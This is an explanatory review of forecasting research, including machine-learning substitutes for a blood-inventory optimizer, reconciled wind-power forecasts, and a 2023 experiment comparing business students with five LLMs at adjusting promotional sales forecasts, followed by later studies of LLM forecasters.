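| Ridge regression | 78.23 | 7.22 | 209 |
| LightGBM, Huber loss | 78.43 | 5.13 | 58 |
| Support vector regression | 78.49 | 7.47 | 21 |
| LightGBM, squared error | 80.06 | 7.49 | 71 |
| Neural network | 84.95 | 5.91 | 411 |
| Current policy | 119.49 | 3.12 | – |

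The best model's decisions cost less than 3% more than the optimizer's and 36% less than current policy. Its success depended on the loss function, the measure of error that a model minimizes during training. The same LightGBM method cost 5% more when it minimized squared errors instead of absolute ones. Abolghasemi and colleagues recommend absolute error for problems like this one, in which most of the correct decisions are zero. If a hospital sends 10 units on one day in ten and none on the others, the single daily prediction with the lowest absolute error is 0, which is correct on most days, while the one with the lowest squared error is 1.

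The current policy had the lowest shortage cost, but it held nearly twice as much stock. A hospital manager might reasonably prefer that, so the ranking depends on how heavily the model penalizes shortages. In the published version, *Machine learning for satisficing operational decision making*, Abolghasemi, Abbasi and HosseiniFard (2025) put the extra cost over the optimizer at 2%. They also report shortage costs 6% lower than under "an empirical policy", which can't be the comparison with current policy in the table.

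The researchers estimate the time saved only roughly, saying that a trained model gives an answer in seconds while the optimizer may need a few minutes. That difference hardly matters for a decision that hospitals make once a day. It would matter more in a larger network or where decisions are continuous. Using the model could also let a hospital avoid paying for commercial software, but someone must first run the optimizer thousands of times to produce the training data.

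A predicted decision may also be impossible to carry out. The violations in the table are cases where a model's predicted decision required more blood than was available. The best model produced only 21 violations in 814,000 stock and order records, but a hospital would still need a check to catch them. A trained model may also stop working if the problem changes, for instance if a fifth hospital joins the network, according to the book chapter.

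### Are reconciled wind forecasts worth more?

Supporters of reconciliation often argue that forecasts that add up lead to better decisions. Abolghasemi tested this claim on wind power with Daniele Girolimetto and Tommaso Di Fonzo of the University of Padua. *Balancing Accuracy and Costs in Cross-Temporal Hierarchies* describes the work and was released as a preprint in 2024, then published in *Applied Energy* in 2025. They used 15 months of data from two British wind farms, recorded every 10 minutes. The forecasts had to add up across turbines and over time, so that six 10-minute forecasts summed to the forecast for the hour.

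Reconciliation methods normally estimate forecast errors from the data used to fit the model. The three researchers instead used errors from a separate 92-day period, because a model tends to fit its own training data too well. In a second change to the usual methods, they compared a full hierarchy of ten time intervals, from 10 minutes to 8 hours, with a smaller "decision-based" one that stopped at an hour.

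With the full hierarchy, the best method had a squared error 17.5% below that of a naive forecast, compared with 6.8% for the unreconciled LightGBM forecasts. Much of the gain came from using the separate errors, since the same method was only 10.7% better than naive with the usual ones. However, a much simpler method that needs no error estimates reached 16.3%.

To measure decision costs, they assumed that a wind farm must declare its output in advance. If it produces less, it pays a penalty, and if it produces more, it can't sell the excess. They calculated:

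penalty = (forecast − actual) ÷ actual

lost revenue = (actual − forecast) ÷ forecast

A farm that declares 100 units but produces 80 incurs a 25% penalty, and one that declares 80 but produces 100 loses 25% in revenue.

No method was best on both penalties and lost revenue. Unreconciled 10-minute forecasts were cautious, with the lowest penalties and the highest lost revenue. At 8 hours, unreconciled forecasts tended to be too high, which reversed the pattern. Reconciling with the full hierarchy reduced lost revenue but gave less protection against penalties, while the smaller hierarchy offered a compromise between the two. The smaller hierarchy also cut computing time by 2% to 3% for simple methods and up to 93% for advanced ones, according to *Improving cross-temporal forecasts reconciliation accuracy and utility in energy market* (Abolghasemi, Girolimetto and Di Fonzo, 2025).

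Reconciliation made these forecasts more accurate, but whether it made them more valuable depends on prices that the study leaves out. The study expresses its two costs as percentages, but a real market might charge far more for a missing megawatt-hour than a farm earns from an extra one. The costs may also fall on different parties. *Value-oriented forecast reconciliation for renewables in electricity markets* (2025) points out that parties with their own costs must first agree on how to reconcile their forecasts.

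## The 2023 experiment comparing people with language models

### From planners to LLMs

Abolghasemi's studies of promotions compared formulas with company forecasters who adjusted forecasts by hand. By 2023, a company could ask an LLM to make those adjustments instead, but there was little evidence on how well it would do. In *Humans vs Large Language Models* (2023), Abolghasemi, Odkhishig Ganbold and Kristian Rotaru gave the same sales forecasting task to 123 people and five LLMs. Ganbold worked at the Royal Melbourne Hospital and the University of Melbourne, and Rotaru worked in accounting and brain research at Monash University.

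The three revised their preprint in May 2024. The final version, *Humans vs. large language models* (Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru, 2025), appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, and its abstract reports much the same findings. It was one of 21 papers in a special issue on human judgment. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues call human judgment "a double-edged sword". People can spot changes that a model misses, but they also see patterns that aren't there.

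The experiment seems to have grown out of Abolghasemi's earlier work. The sales data came from an Australian maker of health and breakfast products that sells through two main retailers. This may be the same company that supplied the hierarchies of breakfast products in his earlier research, since the description fits both. One of the statistical forecasts came from dynamic linear regression, which Abolghasemi had tested on promotions in 2020. The design was standard in research on judgmental forecasting, but giving LLMs the same task as people, in the same week of August 2023, was new.

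### The task

Each participant saw 24 periods of sales for each of 24 products and had to forecast sales in the 25th period. They also learned whether the product would be on promotion and whether the "external impact", a summary of competitors' activity, would be positive or negative. The impact was positive if the company had a major sale and its competitors didn't, and negative if the competitors had one and the company didn't. It could change sales by up to 10%.

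Finally, participants saw one of two statistical forecasts. The baseline forecast used exponential smoothing and ignored promotions, while the advanced forecast accounted for them. Neither included the external impact. For example, if the baseline forecast is 1,000 units, past promotions have doubled sales, and a promotion is due with a positive external impact, a sensible forecast would be between 2,000 and 2,200 units.

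The experiment had six conditions. Four were for promotion periods and combined each of the two forecasts with each of the two kinds of external impact. The other two were for ordinary periods and combined the baseline forecast with each kind of impact.

The participants were graduate students at an Australian business school, with an average age of 24 and about a year and a half of business experience. All had completed a course in time series forecasting. They worked from a chart, had no time limit and earned between AUD 5 and AUD 20, depending on their accuracy.

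The LLMs were OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing and Meta's Llama 2. All five received the same prompt, which repeated most of the students' instructions but gave the data as a table instead of a chart. The prompt included no instruction to explain the reasoning before giving a forecast. Some of the differences between people and LLMs could therefore come from the format or the prompt.

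Abolghasemi and colleagues expected the LLMs to be more accurate than people, to make better use of the advanced forecast and to handle promotions better. They reasoned that LLMs can process a lot of data and don't have human biases, such as people's tendency to stay too close to the first number they see.

### What the experiment found

To compare the forecasters, the researchers fitted this model:

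APE = b₀ + b₁ × actual sales + difference for each LLM + forecaster effect + remaining error

Here b₀, about 14%, is people's average error before a small correction for sales volume. The forecaster effect allows for some people forecasting better than others, though it explained less than 1% of the remaining variation. The last column of the table gives the estimated difference for each LLM in percentage points, with a 95% interval calculated from its standard error. The median for people is the median of the 123 individual medians.

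| Forecaster | Forecasts | Left unchanged | Median APE, promotion | Median APE, no promotion | Average APE compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2,866 | 2 | 8.0% | 7.1% | – |
| ChatGPT-4 | 24 | 2 | 10.3% | 5.2% | +0.7 (−4.5 to 5.9) |
| Bing | 23 | 0 | 10.3% | 5.7% | +2.7 (−2.5 to 8.0) |
| Bard | 20 | 16 | 19.8% | 7.4% | +4.9 (−0.7 to 10.5) |
| Llama 2 | 19 | 11 | 23.3% | 5.0% | +9.2 (3.5 to 14.9) |
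| ChatGPT-3.5 | 21 | 0 | 35.8% | 4.5% | +14.8 (9.3 to 20.3) |

ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were clearly less accurate than people. ChatGPT-4, Bing and Bard did not differ significantly from people, so the results did not support the hypothesis that LLMs would be more accurate.

Promotions were the main source of forecasting error. They raised the average error by 3.3 points for people, 21 for Llama 2 and 30.5 for ChatGPT-3.5. The 4.7-point rise for ChatGPT-4 was not significant.

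The sizes of the adjustments help explain these results. People raised the baseline forecasts by an average of 708 units and lowered the advanced ones by 11. ChatGPT-4's average adjustments were almost the same, up 706 and down 16. ChatGPT-3.5 raised the baseline forecasts by only 15 units, so it mostly failed to add the promotion uplift. It lowered the advanced forecasts by 846, removing much of the uplift they already contained.

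### How much the comparison proves

The experiment has too little data to show that ChatGPT-4 and Bing are about as accurate as people, as Abolghasemi and colleagues describe them. ChatGPT-4's interval runs from 4.5 points better than people to 5.9 points worse, and a company would care about a difference of either size. Each LLM made at most one forecast per product. Because an LLM can give different answers to the same prompt, a second run might have changed the order of the middle three. The experiment also compared the LLMs with individual people, and averaging several people's forecasts would probably have reduced the human errors.

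The researchers also write that people generally had the lowest errors. Yet in periods without promotions, every LLM except Bard had a lower median error than people, and Bing's was slightly lower overall, at 7.7% against 8.1%. People did better mainly because they handled promotions better, and promotions occurred in 17 of the 24 periods to forecast, compared with only 65 of the 600 periods in the data. The same forecasters might rank differently at a company with fewer promotions. The figures also imply that participants had an average of only about two past promotions per product to learn from, which is very little for a person or an LLM.

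With advanced forecasts, Bard's median error was 3.9%, the lowest of any forecaster, mostly because of the regression that produced those forecasts. The researchers suggest that Bard had a strength in more complex situations, but it returned the forecast it received in 16 of 20 cases, including six of the eight with advanced forecasts. During promotions generally, the forecasts Bard left unchanged had a median error of 22.7%, and they were often baseline forecasts that ignored the promotions.

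People, by contrast, changed all but 2 of 2,866 forecasts, although they rated the advanced forecast as the most important information they had, at 5.8 out of 7. Their median error with advanced forecasts was 7.6%, compared with 4.5% for the six that Bard copied. The two figures cover different sets of products, so they don't prove that copying was more accurate, but some students would probably have done better to change less. The external impact justified a change of up to 10%.

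Another of the paper's conclusions is that advanced forecasts don't always help. Overall, people's errors were 0.8 points higher with them, a difference that was not significant. However, advanced forecasts appeared only in promotion periods, which are harder to forecast, while many of the baseline forecasts were for ordinary periods, so it is fairer to compare the two within promotions. There, the advanced forecast increased people's error by 4.8 points when the external impact was positive and reduced it by 5.6 points when it was negative.

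Even those numbers may reflect the products more than the forecasts. The counts in the appendices suggest that each product appeared in only one condition, with about four products in each of the four promotion conditions. A single unusually volatile product would therefore raise everyone's error in its condition. The statistical model accounts for differences between people but otherwise treats the 2,866 human forecasts as separate evidence, even though they cover only 24 products. This makes the effects of promotions and advanced forecasts look more certain than they are.

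The preprint's abstract reports larger errors under positive external impacts, but the journal version's abstract omits this finding. In the revised analysis, the effect on people was −0.1 points and not significant.

The abstract also calls the participants "human experts". They had some training but little experience, and they lacked the inside knowledge that leads planners to override forecasts. The researchers did collect forecasts from one expert at the company, whose APE averaged 6.1%, with a median of 5.6% against 8.1% for the students. Promotions raised the expert's average only to 6.8%. One expert is too few to generalize from, but the result suggests that LLMs might have compared less well with experienced planners.

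### What the researchers recommend

Abolghasemi and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They call for tests with experienced retail forecasters and more realistic scenarios, and they note that newer LLMs could give different results. They also warn that LLMs can produce plausible but false information and may lack recent data, so a person should check their forecasts.

The researchers advise combining LLMs with human judgment, and suggest varying how much each contributes according to the conditions. They also propose that a company's forecasters log each adjustment, the reason for it and how accurate it proved. Forecasters could then use an LLM trained on that log for advice on similar cases. This would address a weakness of the experiment, which gave the LLMs no information about the company beyond a short table. The researchers also recommend studying whether people who rely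 on LLMs become better or worse at forecasting over time.

The experiment did not test any combination of people and language models. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) tested one in *AI-augmented predictions*, with 991 participants, though not on sales forecasts. They gave people one of two LLM assistants, one designed to give high-quality advice and the other to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened before. Both improved people's accuracy, so part of the benefit may have come from thinking a question through with an assistant, whatever the quality of its advice.

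### Later evidence on LLM forecasters

All five LLMs from the 2023 experiment are now out of date, so their scores reflect what was available that August. Much of the later research comparing LLMs with people concerns a different task, estimating the probability of an event. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe updated results from ForecastBench, a benchmark that tracks LLMs on such questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compares LLMs with people with good records on the prediction site Metaculus. It distinguishes this kind of forecasting, which relies on a few facts or rules of thumb, from forecasting with a model trained on plenty of recurring data. An LLM that is good at judging whether a law will pass may still be bad at estimating how many boxes of cereal will sell at half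 price.

Systems in which an LLM adjusts a statistical forecast are closer to Abolghasemi's task. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the travel company Trip.com for daily ticket sales on a single Chinese air route. The LLM can look up holidays and past sales, but it can't overwrite the original forecast and must give evidence for every change. These restrictions make it easier to catch errors like ChatGPT-3.5's removal of the promotion uplift.

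For the nine days of the 2026 Spring Festival, when sales on the route fell sharply, the adjusted forecasts had an average APE of 33%. The average was 263% for the unadjusted forecasts and 156% for those from Prophet, a widely used forecasting program that had been given the holiday dates. Over a longer test of 126 days, the LLM's average APE was 19% and Prophet's was 27%, but Prophet's average error in units was slightly lower. The LLM made its largest corrections by substituting sales from the previous year's festival. A simple rule that did the same might have worked nearly as well, but Liao and colleagues compared their system only with the two forecasting programs.

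LLMs can also make a good forecast worse. In *JudgeCast* (2026), an LLM adjusts electricity price forecasts by judging how far each outside factor should push the price up or down. The paper's examples of failure include adjustments in the wrong direction and adjustments to forecasts that were already close to the actual price. The students adjusted nearly every forecast, so they probably changed some that were already close too.

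Later studies suggest that LLMs can have human biases. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports a repeat of an earlier demand forecasting experiment with LLMs in place of people. Like people, the LLMs reacted too strongly to recent changes when demand was stable and too weakly when it was unstable, although their decisions were on average closer to optimal than people's. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) gives an example of an LLM that interpreted random variation as a cooling of demand. Standard formulas did better than LLMs when demand was stable in this way. But when demand really did jump from 100 to 200 units, an LLM detected the change immediately, whereas a formula based on past averages is slow to respond.

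An LLM might be more useful for checking forecasts than for changing them, because a retailer with millions of products can't have a person look at each one. In *The Forecast Critic* (2025), a study from Amazon, Bhan, Zhang and colleagues showed LLMs charts of past sales with a forecast and asked whether the forecast was reasonable. They had made half of the forecasts wrong on purpose, for example by adding false spikes or changing the trend. On F1, a score out of 1 that accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, the best LLM scored 0.88 and a human expert scored 0.97.

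The best score with information about promotions was 0.84. Every LLM had the most difficulty with forecasts that left out the sales increase expected from a promotion. This is the error a retailer would most want to catch, and Bard made it when it copied a baseline forecast.

Bhan and colleagues then tried the method on 1,000 forecasts of real product sales. The forecasts that the LLMs flagged as unreasonable had median errors 17% to 74% higher than the rest. But one LLM flagged only 2% of the forecasts and another nearly 40%, which would be far too many for a large retailer to review. The study used LLMs from the first half of 2025, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on the artificial errors than the newer Claude 4 models, so a company can't assume that the latest LLM will be the best checker.

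Microsoft already uses LLMs in a similar supporting role. According to *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025), its planners used to spend several days each month working out why the demand plan for server hardware had changed, often with help from data scientists and engineers. An LLM now compares the old and new plans and emails the planners a report explaining the changes and pointing out possible errors. The planners review the report and decide what to correct.
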